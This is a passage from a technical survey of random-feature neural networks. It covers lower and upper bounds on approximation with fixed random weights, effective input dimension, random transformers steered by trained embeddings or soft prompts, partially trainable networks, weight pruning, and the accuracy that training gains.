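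A NeurIPS reviewer who recommended rejecting Yehudai and Shamir's paper asked why exponentially large coefficients should mean that a model cannot learn. According to the paper, networks with exponentially large weights generally cannot be trained efficiently. Cancellation also magnifies errors. In the example, an error of 0.0001 in one neuron's output changes the result by 0.1, and weights of 10²⁰ would require the features to be exact to more than twenty digits. The limit on weight size therefore restricts little in the case of leftover random weights, because the trained layers that read W0 have weights of ordinary size.

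The same reviewer asked how large d must be before the theorem applies, and the paper gives no values for its constants. These constants matter at realistic sizes. At d = 100, the denominator 200d⁴ is 2 × 10¹⁰, so the lower bound on r·maxᵢ|aᵢ| reaches 1 only if c is at least about 0.24. At d = 1,000, c = 0.033 is enough. The exponential eventually outgrows the denominator for any positive c, but the theorem does not show that this has happened at the width of a particular network.

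Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the readout weights was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues confirmed this for Theorem 4.2. The original proof bounds each feature's contribution, so it has to multiply that bound by the feature's readout weight. Kamath and colleagues instead use the counting argument, which allows readout weights of any size.

The lower bound on the number of features uses the statistical query dimension of a class of functions, which is the largest number t for which the class contains t functions of mean square 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/(2t). For the class of waves like ψ pointed in different directions, t is exponential in d. If the loss is half the squared error, reaching an expected loss of ε on every function in the class takes at least (1 − 4ε)t features.

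Kamath and colleagues combine this count with Yehudai and Shamir's result on ψ, then follow the same outline. Their class contains all ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length at most order d³ and biases of at most order d⁴, again with Gaussian inputs. For any feature distribution, exponentially many features are needed to bring the expected squared error on every neuron in this class below a fixed level less than 1/2. If the distribution is rotationally symmetric, the expected error is again independent of the neuron's direction, by the rotation argument.

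This removes the question about readout weights, but it does not change what the result means for rough copies. The neurons in the class can still have weight vectors of length d³, so a squared error of 1/2 can correspond to a relative error of order 1/d⁶.

### Later work on accuracy

Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks and linear methods*, improve the accuracy. They object that Yehudai and Shamir limit the readout weights and leave the bias unspecified, so the hard neuron is not fully explicit. Their own result does not limit the readout weights, and its target is the fully specified neuron max(0, v·x), where v is a unit vector, there is no bias, and the inputs x are uniform on the unit sphere.

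The method uses the eigenvalues of a kernel instead of waves. Let k(x, x′) be the average of σ(v·x)σ(v·x′) over all directions v, where σ is the ReLU. As in principal component analysis, but with the neurons σ(v·x) in place of data points, the m fixed features that best approximate the neurons on average are the m leading eigenfunctions of k, which are polynomials on the sphere. Their average squared error is exactly the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

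By estimating the eigenvalues, Wu and Long show that with any m fixed features, and readout weights of any size, the average squared error is at least

C · m^(−3/(d−1)),

where C shrinks only as some power of 1/d. The power of m is so small that adding features barely helps. At d = 100, m has to grow by a factor of 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, to halve this bound. For random features whose distribution treats all directions alike, the expected error satisfies the same bound for every v.

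The strength of this bound depends on C. For ReLU neurons, the theorem does not specify the power of 1/d in C. For step neurons, which output 1 when v·x is positive and 0 otherwise, Wu and Long give C = 1/d, and the exponent of m becomes −1/(d − 1). A step neuron has mean square 1/2, so at d = 100 a million features of any kind leave an average relative error of at least 1.7%, and a trillion still leave at least 1.5%. An error of this size could matter in practice, unlike one of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If a network's inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions and it needs many step functions, each correct to within 1%, it could not get them from random features at any feasible width.

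Even so, Wu and Long prove failure only at an error level that shrinks as d grows, not at a constant relative error. They count a target as exponentially hard if the error stays above some power of 1/d for every number of features up to exp(d).

Their result depends on the kink in the ReLU. Many networks use smooth activation functions such as the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU. For a large family that includes the GELU, Wu and Long show that m fixed polynomials can approximate any neuron with a unit-length weight vector, with a squared error of at most a constant times d/m. This is partly because v·x is typically about 1/√d on the unit sphere, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short range. Exponential hardness returns when the weights are long enough to make the bend sharp. For the arctangent activation, a length of d^C with any C above 1/2 is enough. Lengthening the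 weights of a ReLU neuron without a bias doesn't have this effect, because its kink is already sharp.

The accuracy condition cannot be removed entirely for ReLU neurons. Hsu and colleagues prove that, on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, random ReLU features can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to any fixed error, using a number of features that grows only polynomially with d. These functions include any ReLU neuron with a unit-length weight vector, so an exponential lower bound for such a neuron on the cube is possible only if the required accuracy becomes finer as d grows.

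## The view that random features suffice for smooth functions and low-dimensional inputs

With enough random ReLU neurons, some readout of them can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun, Gilbert and Tewari, 2019) proves this for a broad class of weight distributions, but does not give the number of neurons needed. The case for random features therefore rests on theorems that give a number that does not grow exponentially with the input dimension d. These theorems require either that the target function changes slowly with the input or that the inputs vary mostly in a few directions.

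### Width and steepness

Hsu and colleagues measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Their inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, and ε is the root mean square error that the readout may leave. For the hardest function with Lipschitz constant L, the number of random ReLU neurons needed is exponential in the smaller of

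(L²/ε²)·log(dε²/L² + 2) and d·log(L²/(ε²d) + 2).

The upper and lower bounds on the number of random features agree up to a constant factor in the exponent. With as many features as the upper bound, any given function with this Lipschitz constant has a good enough readout in at least 90% of random draws. With only as many as the lower bound, there is some such function for which at least half of the draws have no good enough readout, however large the readout weights are.

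If L²/ε² is smaller than d, the expression that starts with L²/ε² is the smaller one, and the width grows as a power of d with an exponent roughly proportional to L²/ε². The width is therefore polynomial in d for fixed L and ε. If L²/ε² is larger than d, the other expression is smaller and the width is exponential in d, although for fixed d it grows only as a power of L/ε.

For d = 1,000 and L = 1, the smaller expression is about 93 at ε = 0.2, 250 at ε = 0.1, 600 at ε = 0.05 and 1,280 at ε = 0.025. Each of these halvings of the error more than doubles the exponent. Once L²/ε² exceeds d, each further halving adds at most about 1,390. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in front of these expressions, so the figures show how fast the exponent grows but not the width itself.

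Smoother functions need fewer features at high accuracy. Hsu and colleagues also treat periodic functions whose derivatives up to order s have a combined size of at most γ. For these functions, (γ/ε)^(2/s) replaces L²/ε², apart from factors that depend on s. Halving the error ε multiplies this quantity by 4 if s = 1, but only by about 1.4 if s = 4.

### Building a function from random neurons

The proof of the upper bound starts by writing the target as a weighted sum of waves, sin(πK·x) and cos(πK·x), where K is a vector of whole numbers. Each wave is scaled to mean square 1 and has coefficient α_K. Taking the gradient multiplies the size of a wave by π‖K‖, so the mean squared gradient of the target is π² Σ α_K²‖K‖², which cannot exceed L². The waves with ‖K‖ above some cutoff k therefore account for at most L²/(π²k²) of the target's mean square. Dropping them adds a root mean square error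 of at most L/(πk), so a cutoff of order L/ε is enough.

This calculation assumes that the target takes the same values on opposite faces of the cube. For other targets, Hsu and colleagues first extend the function by reflection to a periodic one on a larger cube, which raises the cutoff by a constant factor.

The number of waves left is the number of integer vectors of length at most k. The bound has two expressions because the estimate of this count depends on how k² compares with d. Each vector has at most k² nonzero entries, so if k² is less than d, the count is roughly the number of ways to choose k² coordinates out of d. If k² is much larger than d, the count is close to the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius k, which is exponential in d.

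Each wave depends only on K·x, so it is a curve in one variable. ReLU neurons that point along K and bend at different places can add up to any such curve, as they did for the zigzag in the single-neuron proof. A smooth curve needs a continuous range of bends, so the whole sum of waves becomes an average over random neurons,

P(x) = E[h(w, b)·max(0, w·x − b)].

The distribution of w and b depends on d, L and ε, and only the function h depends on the target. Hsu and colleagues then replace the average with r random draws and give neuron i the readout weight h(wᵢ, bᵢ)/r. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√r, so keeping it fixed requires r to grow with the square of the size of h. That size depends on the number of waves.

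The resulting width is of order (L⁶d²/ε⁶)·Q², where Q is the number of whole-number vectors of length at most 2L/ε. This width is polynomial in d at a fixed L/ε, but the degree can be very high. For L/ε = 2, a crude approximation, Q grows like d¹⁶ and the width like d³⁴. At d = 100 this is more than 10⁴⁵ neurons. The lower bound is a quarter of the number of whole-number vectors of length at most L/(18ε). When L/ε is below 18, the only such vector is zero, so the bound is trivial. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth in d at a fixed L/ε, but it doesn't show that a layer of realistic width is enough.

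The upper bound also uses a weight distribution chosen to suit L and ε. Training usually starts from a simpler distribution, often with every bias at zero, so the bound does not directly apply to leftover random weights.

### Why a single neuron can be both easy and hard

A ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1 has Lipschitz constant 1. Without a bias, its root mean square on the cube is about 0.41, so an error of ε = 0.1 is a relative squared error of about 6%. At that fixed accuracy, a width polynomial in d suffices.

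Yehudai and Shamir's exponential bound concerns far more accurate copies. Substituting its values, L = d³ and ε² = 1/50, gives L²/ε² = 50d⁶. This is far larger than d, so Hsu and colleagues' upper bound is also exponential in d.

The different input distributions do not explain the difference between the two results. Hsu and colleagues sketch a version of their argument for Gaussian inputs, with a width of roughly (dL/ε) to a power of order L²/ε². This is again polynomial in d if L and ε are fixed. For a rough copy of one neuron, the degree thresholds still give a far more useful estimate of the width.

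### Training a wide network on low-degree polynomials

Yehudai and Shamir also have a positive theorem, which covers training as well as approximation. The inputs have length at most 1 and can follow any distribution, and the labels y are −1 or 1. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when the output f(x) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. For any polynomial of degree at most k with coefficients no larger than α, gradient descent on all the weights of a wide enough network reaches, at some step, an expected loss at most ε above that of the polynomial.

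Yehudai and Shamir's proof keeps training in the lazy regime, so the network does almost as well as the best readout of moderate size over its random starting features. The rest of the proof resembles the argument for waves. They write the polynomial as an average over random neurons and show that a large enough sample of neurons comes close to that average.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function whose Taylor series contains the degrees that the polynomial uses. The width must be at least

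(64β⁶Λ²/ε⁴)·log(1/δ), with β = α^k·(A/a)^k·(12d)^(2k²).

Here Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, a and A are lower and upper bounds on its first k Taylor coefficients, and δ is the probability that the random initialization is unsuitable. Training takes 4β²/ε² steps.

For a fixed degree, both numbers are polynomial in d, but they are enormous. Even with α = 1 and A = a, the factor β⁶ is (12d)^(12k²). At d = 100, this is about 9 × 10³⁶ for a linear target and more than 10¹⁴⁷ for a quadratic, yet d random linear features can represent any linear target exactly. Hsu and colleagues point out that Yehudai and Shamir require the approximation to hold at every input, not just on average, which makes the bound more pessimistic. The theorem therefore shows that training can learn low-degree polynomials through random features, but the degree thresholds are a better guide to how many features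 are needed.

### Effective dimension

The thresholds depend on d, which so far has been the number of input coordinates. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) show in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that a smaller number can replace d. In their model, each input has a signal part in d₀ dimensions and a noise part in the other d − d₀. Each signal coordinate has variance s² > 1, and each noise coordinate has variance 1. The target depends only on the signal part.

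The effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and d/s². The degree thresholds for both random features and kernel machines keep the same form, but with powers of the effective dimension instead of powers of d. The theorem for random features assumes a smooth activation function.

We can see why from a single random neuron. Its weight vector w is equally likely to point in any direction, so the signal contributes variance d₀s²/d to w·x and the noise contributes (d − d₀)/d. When s² is larger than about d/d₀, most of the variance in w·x comes from the signal, and the layer behaves as if its inputs had only d₀ dimensions. The weights don't need to be aligned with the signal, because the inputs are already large in those directions.

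With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the effective dimension is 1,024 when s² is close to 1. Fitting a quadratic then takes on the order of a million random features, and fitting a polynomial of degree 4 takes about 10¹². When s² = 16, the effective dimension is 64, and the counts fall to about 4,096 and 17 million. When s² is 64 or more, the effective dimension is 16, and the counts are about 256 and 65,536. These counts are only orders of magnitude, since the theorem describes the limit of large d.

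Ghorbani and colleagues show that a network whose hidden weights can be chosen needs a width that depends on d₀ and not on s. This approximation result does not prove that training finds those weights. It does show that the network's width advantage over random features largely disappears when the effective dimension falls to d₀, because the two then have the same thresholds to within one degree.

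### Tests on synthetic data and photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the theory with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, using a target that was the sum of three equally large parts of degree 2, 3 and 4. They fitted about 10,000 models, all with ReLU neurons, using about a million training examples and varying s² from 1 to 512. The random-feature models had up to 711,680 neurons, and the fully trained networks had up to 10,000.

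The error of the random-feature models depended strongly on s², but the curves for different values of s² nearly coincided when plotted against the logarithm of the width divided by the logarithm of the effective dimension, as the theory predicts. The trained networks had lower errors and were much less sensitive to s². Random features also did better than the tangent features of a lazy network with the same number of parameters. The theory also explains this, because only a fraction of the tangent parameters are useful, roughly the effective dimension divided by d.

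Another test varied the number of examples from 50 to 100,000 and compared trained networks with the kernel machine for lazy training. The kernel machine's error was much higher, and its curves again nearly coincided after the same rescaling. The trained networks also got worse as the effective dimension rose, though more slowly. The approximation theorem does not predict this, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain it.

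The next experiment used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. Most of the variation in these images is in their low frequencies, meaning broad patterns of light and dark rather than fine detail. On the original images, random features, lazy models and trained networks all had similar accuracy. The random-feature model had 321,126 neurons and the trained network had 4,096, which gave them about the same number of trainable parameters.

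The experimenters next added noise to the high frequencies of both the training and test images, so that the inputs varied more evenly in all directions. The random-feature and lazy models lost accuracy rapidly, while the trained network lost less. The experimenters repeated the test on greyscale photographs of airplanes and cats, with 10,000 training images. The trained network beat the lazy kernel machine by 0.6 percentage points without noise and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image.

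These results support the idea that fixed features work well on ordinary images because the images have a low effective dimension. The evidence is indirect, since real images do not follow the two-part model and the noise makes the task harder for every method. But the trained network lost less accuracy under the same noise, so the harder task cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy with fixed features.

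### Steep targets and low-variance directions

One objection to this view is that the functions a network needs may be steep. Doubling the Lipschitz constant L has the same effect on the bound as halving ε, and composition can make L grow quickly. Composing five functions that each have a constant of 4 can produce one with a constant of 1,024. Sun and colleagues prove that composing functions that random ReLU features approximate easily can produce functions that are substantially harder for them, although deeper networks approximate the compositions efficiently. In their experiments on such targets, trained three-layer networks outperformed both random features and trained two-layer networks.

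The sine of ten summed coordinates needs more than 4 trillion random neurons at d = 100, yet its Lipschitz constant is only π√10, or about 10. So a function can require an impractical number of random neurons without being extremely steep. But a target with Lipschitz constant 1 can contain this wave only with an amplitude of about 0.1 or less. Random features that miss the wave may still fit the rest of the function, and whether that is good enough depends on how the output will be used.

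Another reply is that the target may depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this by replacing the lowest frequencies of each image with random values that had the same means and covariances. The inputs kept their high-variance directions, but those directions no longer carried information about the class. They compared trained networks with the matching lazy kernel machines, using two- and three-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The lazy models matched the trained networks fairly well on the original images, but lost accuracy much faster as the share of replaced frequencies grew. These models include tangent features, so their drop in accuracy was not due to training only the readout.

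In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) work out when low effective dimension helps if the variance falls off gradually, sharpening bounds from *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025). Their inputs are Gaussian, with variance in direction j proportional to j^(−α). The effective dimension is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It grows like d^(1−α) if α is between 0 and 1, and stays bounded if α is above 1. This definition also agrees with the two-part model to within a factor of about two.

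The target in the model is a sum of products of coordinates, where the product of coordinates i₁, …, i_m has a coefficient proportional to (i₁⋯i_m)^(−ω). A large ω concentrates the target in the directions where the inputs vary most. If ω is above 1/2 and α is below 1, a kernel machine can learn the part of degree m from about d^(m(1−α)) examples instead of d^m. With α = 1/2, learning a quadratic takes on the order of d examples instead of d².

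If ω is below 1/2, most of the target lies in the many directions with little variance. The kernel machine still needs on the order of d^m examples to learn degree m, for any α below 1, although it learns more of that degree from a given multiple of d^m examples. The inputs can be the same in both cases, so a low effective dimension does not by itself make a function easy to learn with fixed features. For leftover random weights, it therefore matters both how a layer's inputs vary and whether the function that later layers need depends on the directions with the most variance.

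## The view that random weights compute a great deal once trained parts surround them

The lower bounds assume that training changes only a linear readout. On the third view, random weights can compute far more when training also changes what comes before them, adjusts some of the neurons among them, or selects which of them to keep.

### Training both ends of a random transformer

A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits. An embedding table gives each token a vector, and a second table adds a vector for its position. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes into each vector a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. It then applies a small neural network to each position separately. Finally, a linear map called the unembedding turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

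In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the two embedding tables and the unembedding, and kept everything between them at its random starting values. Their main networks had two layers and a hidden size (the number of entries in each vector) of 1,024. For the first task below, they trained about 204,000 parameters and left 25.2 million unchanged.

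The tasks were:

- modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 198 and gives the remainder after division by 199
- needle in a haystack, in which it reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, sees one marker again and must give its value
- decimal addition of two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit in reverse order
- parenthesis balancing, in which it decides whether up to 60 parentheses are correctly nested.

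The table gives the median accuracy on test examples over ten random starts.

| Task | All weights trained | Embedding and unembedding trained | Only embedding trained | Only unembedding trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% |

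The last column is an ordinary random-feature model. It fitted 47.9% of the training pairs on modular addition but did no better than guessing on new pairs. Even its 92.3% on parentheses is unimpressive, because a simplified transformer whose attention only adds up the preceding tokens reached 97.3%. Training the embedding instead was enough for three of the four tasks, so most of the improvement came from the trained part in front of the random weights.

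These results required a large hidden size. With a hidden size of 16, the random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained transformer of the same size scored 97.2%.

### How a trained embedding helps

For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embedding placed the numbers around circles. Fully trained transformers often do the same. If the number a has the angle 2πa/199, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. The coordinates of the sum come from the usual formulas,

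cos(s + t) = cos s cos t − sin s sin t,
sin(s + t) = sin s cos t + cos s sin t.

These are quadratic functions of only four numbers, the sines and cosines of the two angles. There are 15 monomials of degree at most 2 in four variables, and each frozen layer has 4,096 random neurons, so by the degree thresholds, random features should fit these functions easily. The unembedding can then score each possible answer with a linear function of the two coordinates. Zhong and Andreas did not trace the computation in this detail, but two summary measures of the network's behaviour were consistent with an algorithm of this kind.

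Training the embedding therefore changes the distribution of inputs to the random layers, so the assumption that this distribution is fixed does not hold. Training can place the embedding vectors in a few of the 1,024 directions where the random layers already compute something useful. In the modular-addition networks with random layers, ten directions contained 72.9% of the variance of the embeddings and 44.7% of the variance after the second layer, compared with 42.0% and 13.8% in fully trained networks. The ten most variable entries of the embedding vectors contained only about 3% of the variance, so the computation was spread over many entries.

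To test how complex a computation the random layers could perform, Zhong and Andreas trained the input and output layers of a random transformer to imitate other random transformers of various hidden sizes. The error rose sharply as the target's hidden size increased from 12 to 16 and then 32. This fits the idea that random transformers succeed when the computation needs only a few dimensions, but the experiment used only one family of artificial targets.

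### Memorization and language

Memorizing data with no pattern tests whether the random layers can help store information. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of integers and trained two-layer transformers with a hidden size of 128 to memorize the values. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of the values, and the one with random layers recalled 4.5%.

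The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but this explains only part of the difference. It stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, while the fully trained network stored 2.88. At the fully trained network's rate, the random transformer's 262,784 trainable parameters would have stored about 32% of the values.

Language was also difficult. On TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, a random transformer with a hidden size of 512 and about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 14 tokens at each step. Full training lowered the loss to 1.35, or about 4 tokens. A fully trained network with a hidden size of 32 and 0.7 million parameters roughly matched the random one. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. Going from two random layers to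 four made the loss slightly worse.

Random layers with trained input and output layers can carry out some compact algorithms perfectly, but they are a poor substitute for trained layers when a task requires memorizing many facts. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, mention two related findings from 2025. Dong and colleagues found that language models with random, frozen attention perform competitively, and Wang and Lin found that random transformers can memorize finite data sets when only the prompt is trained.

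### Steering a random transformer with a prompt

Hsu and Lai leave every weight of the transformer random, including the embedding and unembedding. (This is Alexander Hsu, not the Hsu cited for the dimension bounds.) Only a soft prompt, a list of vectors placed before the input, depends on the target function. The vectors' entries can be any numbers, so the prompt need not correspond to words. The same prompt must work for every input x.

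They prove that, with probability 1 over the random weights, a suitable prompt makes a single attention layer approximate any function f in a certain class. The inputs must lie on a smooth, bounded k-dimensional surface, which may sit inside a space of much higher dimension d. The function must satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖^α for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1, where α = 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. The model has one attention head and no ReLU neurons, and its hidden size must be well above d.

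The construction starts from n examples, each a point xᵢ with a possibly noisy value yᵢ. A classical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, predicts f(x) by averaging the values of nearby examples:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²).

h determines how near an example must be to count. Expanding the square gives a term in ‖x‖², which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The remaining exponent is x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h², which is linear in x.

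Attention has the same form. It averages one value per prompt vector, with weights proportional to the exponential of a function that is linear in the embedded input. For each example, Hsu and Lai look for a prompt vector pᵢ that gives the right exponent and value. The vector must satisfy d + 2 linear equations: d for the coefficients of x, one for the constant term and one for yᵢ. It has more than d + 2 entries, and random Gaussian weights almost surely make the equations independent, so a solution exists. Raising all the prompt vectors' exponents by the same amount makes the input's attention to itself negligible.

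Each prompt vector thus stores one example, encoded to suit the particular random weights. The weights need no useful structure, since any weights that make the equations independent would work. The attention mechanism provides the exponential and the averaging, and the prompt contains all the information about the target.

The lower bounds do not apply because they assume that only a linear readout depends on the target. The prompt enters inside the exponentials, so changing it changes the functions that the layer averages. The layer's possible outputs therefore do not lie in a small fixed linear space.

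The prompt may have to be extremely long. Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem gives an expected squared error of order

n^(−2α/(2α + k)),

where n is both the number of examples and the length of the prompt. For α = 1, halving the error bound takes a prompt 4 times as long if k = 2, 64 times as long if k = 10 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as long if k = 100. The size of the prompt vectors can also grow with n. No method that learns from noisy examples can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors for every function in the class, so the cost is not specific to random weights. But it makes the theorem a result about what prompts can express, with little bearing on whether they are practical in high dimensions.

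Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on an ordinary sphere (k = 2), with a hidden size of 256. The prompted transformer was almost indistinguishable from the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Prompts found by gradient descent did slightly better than the construction when the embedding and readout were fixed, but failed when these were random too. Hsu and Lai attribute the failure to the very large exponents that their random weights produced. Gradient descent can therefore fail to find a good prompt even when one exists.

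### A few trained neurons among random ones

Another possibility is to train some neurons in a layer and leave the others random. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, study a two-layer network of width m with m₁ trainable neurons and m₀ random ones, under a fully trained readout. Up to an unspecified constant, they bound the squared error by

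[(m₁/κ₁ + m₀/κ₀) / log(m/δ)]^(−p),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The exponent p depends on the class of target functions.

The mismatch constants κ₁ and κ₀ measure how poorly each group's weight distribution suits that class. Each class has an ideal distribution for drawing neurons, and a distribution that matches it perfectly has a mismatch of 1. If the actual distribution produces some necessary kind of neuron only a tenth as often as the ideal one, its mismatch is at least 10. In the bound, each random neuron counts as 1/κ₀ of a well-chosen neuron, so a few well-chosen neurons can outweigh many badly chosen ones.

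He and colleagues work this out for ReLU neurons with biases and inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. They draw the random weights and biases from a Gaussian distribution, multiply the biases by a factor τ and rescale each neuron to a standard length. For this case they use

p = (d + 2)/(d − 1), κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 4√2·τ(d + 1)/d.

A large τ makes a bad starting distribution. If the bias is larger than the length of the weight vector, the neuron is either always on or always off, so it is linear or zero on the whole sphere. At d = 5 and τ = 10, this happens to about five in six random neurons. The formula gives κ₀ ≈ 68, and making about 4.1% of the neurons trainable improves the bound by 90% as much as making all of them trainable.

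The 4.1% figure describes an upper bound on the error in only five dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the required share is about 10% at τ = 10 and 56% at τ = 1. The value of κ₀ is also conservative. He and colleagues estimate that the true mismatch at high accuracy is between a quarter and a half of κ₀. Putting those values into the same formula raises the 4.1% to between 8% and 16%.

After 90% of the improvement, the bound is still far above its final value. It is about 1,600 times as high with no trainable neurons as with all of them trainable, and about 160 times as high with 4.1% trainable.

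The proof also does not fit the trainable neurons to the particular target. It draws them at random from the ideal distribution for the whole class of functions. Training could adapt the neurons to the target, which would break the assumption that the features are fixed in advance, but the bound does not use this freedom. In the proof, even a network with only trainable neurons is a random-feature model with a better distribution. The bound therefore shows that a few trainable neurons can compensate for a badly chosen distribution, but not that they can overcome the lower bounds that hold for every distribution.

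### Random neurons behind trained ones

The three-layer example from He and colleagues comes closer to the third view. The target is the quadratic x₂² + x₃²/2, minus its average, on a three-dimensional cube. The first hidden layer has 20 neurons in ten pairs, and each pair feeds its own block of 20 random neurons in the second layer. The random first-layer neurons almost always depend on x₁, which does not affect the target.

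Training four of the first-layer neurons is enough. One pair can form |x₂|, because |x₂| = max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂), and another can form |x₃|. Each pair feeds 20 random neurons, whose outputs bend at 20 random points along a single line. A trained readout can combine these outputs to approximate a square closely. The upper bound on the relative error falls from 1 with no trained neurons to 0.2 with two and about 0.00025 with four. The corresponding bound for a two-layer network with four trained neurons and the same number of random ones is about 0.012.

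The second-layer neurons keep their random weights, but the trained neurons reduce their input from three dimensions to one. A trained embedding departs from the setting of the lower bounds in the same way. The example is artificial because its designers chose the connections and a first-layer distribution that ignores the relevant coordinates. There is no general theorem yet for deeper networks.

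They also trained networks with up to 15 layers, including the output layer, on three functions of one or two variables, running each setting 21 times for 12,000 steps. In most networks, training a small share of the neurons produced a large part of the improvement. In a five-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer and the GELU activation, two trainable neurons per layer achieved 99% of the reduction in loss on the two-variable function. The remaining loss was still about 375 times that of the fully trained network.

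Another comparison used a six-layer network with 32 trainable neurons in each hidden layer. Adding 224 random neurons to each of those layers reduced the loss by 94%. However, each trainable neuron has a trainable weight for every neuron in the previous layer, so adding random neurons also increased the number of trained weights, which may explain part of the improvement. All of these figures are training losses, so they do not show how well the networks would predict new points.

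### Deleting neurons and deleting weights

Pruning a network, which means deleting parts of it, can also adapt it to a target without changing any remaining weight. The effect depends on whether one deletes whole neurons or single weights.

If the only change allowed to a random two-layer network is deleting whole neurons, the result is still a readout of the original random features, with some weights set to zero and the rest unchanged. Lower bounds that allow readout weights of any size therefore still apply. Conversely, *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that deleting neurons from a large enough random network can approximate any two-layer network with the same hidden weights and bounded readout weights. Deleting neurons is thus about as powerful as training the readout of a random-feature model, although it may need a wider network.

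Deleting individual weights is much more powerful, because it changes what each remaining neuron computes. The same paper is known mainly for showing that deleting weights from a large enough random network can leave a good approximation of any target network with bounded weights.

A simple construction shows how this can work. Suppose that the target network multiplies an input x₁ by a weight of 0.5. Take a random neuron and delete all its incoming weights except the one from x₁, which we call u. Let v be the random weight that carries its output to a neuron in the next layer. If u is positive, the contribution is

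v · max(0, u·x₁) = uv · max(0, x₁).

If uv is close to 0.5, this is the right contribution for positive x₁. A second neuron with a negative u can supply the contribution for negative x₁. If u and v are uniform between −1 and 1, about one neuron in 290 has a positive u and a product uv within 0.01 of 0.5, so a few hundred random neurons are usually enough to imitate one weight.

Repeating this for every input and adding the results in the next layer imitates a whole neuron. For a neuron with 100 inputs, this takes tens of thousands of random neurons, nearly all of which are deleted. The number of random neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially. The random network needs two layers for each layer of the target. It can still imitate a network like the wave ψ, which random features cannot approximate at any feasible width with moderate readout weights.

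This is consistent with the lower bounds, which assume that the features are fixed before the target is known. Here the features depend on the target, because the choice of which incoming weights to delete depends on it. Experiments suggest that such choices can also be found in practice. Zhong and Andreas cite work by Zhou and colleagues and by Ramanujan and colleagues, who found parts of untrained networks that were about as accurate as fully trained networks.

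The information about the target is in the record of which weights remain. In the construction above, each target weight requires two choices of one neuron from about 290, which takes about 16 bits in total. Writing down a number between −1 and 1 to the same accuracy of 0.01 takes about 7 bits. The record therefore contains at least as much information as a direct list of the target's weights, and the random weights only provide the numbers to choose from.

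## How much training gains, and what it costs

A lower bound on random features shows an advantage for training only if training can learn the same target efficiently. Training easily learns a single neuron, but it mostly cannot learn the wave ψ or the parities efficiently, for almost the same reason that random features fail on them. The clearest gains are for functions that depend on a few unknown directions and have a simple part that reveals those directions.

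### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, train one neuron σ(w·x) to match a target neuron σ(v·x), where v has length 1. If σ is the ReLU and the input distribution is the same in every direction, as a standard Gaussian is, gradient descent from a random start finds v with high probability, because the angle between w and v keeps shrinking. They also construct an input distribution on which training almost always fails.

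Earlier work they describe shows that the signal is strong. Suppose that w starts at zero and that the ReLU's slope at zero is taken to be positive. The first gradient step then moves w along the average of σ(v·x)x, which is exactly v/2 for Gaussian inputs. Estimating this average from n examples leaves an error of length about √(d/2n). For d = 1,000, a sample of 100,000 examples is enough to copy the neuron with a relative error of about 2%. The degree thresholds imply that the same accuracy requires somewhat more than d², or a million, random features.

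At this accuracy, training therefore saves a factor proportional to d. The saving becomes exponential only at the extreme accuracy in the 2019 theorems on random features. A trained neuron can reach that accuracy because it converges to the target itself.

The target neuron in those theorems also has a bias, which this guarantee does not cover. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (2021) studies that case. Adding a bias creates another way training can fail, because a neuron that starts with a large negative bias is off on almost every input and so has almost no gradient.

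### The wave ψ

Random features fail at a constant relative error on the zigzag wave ψ(w*·x), and training probably fails on it too. For a network N of any design, the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to a weight θ is

2⟨N, ∂N/∂θ⟩ − 2⟨ψ(w*·x), ∂N/∂θ⟩.

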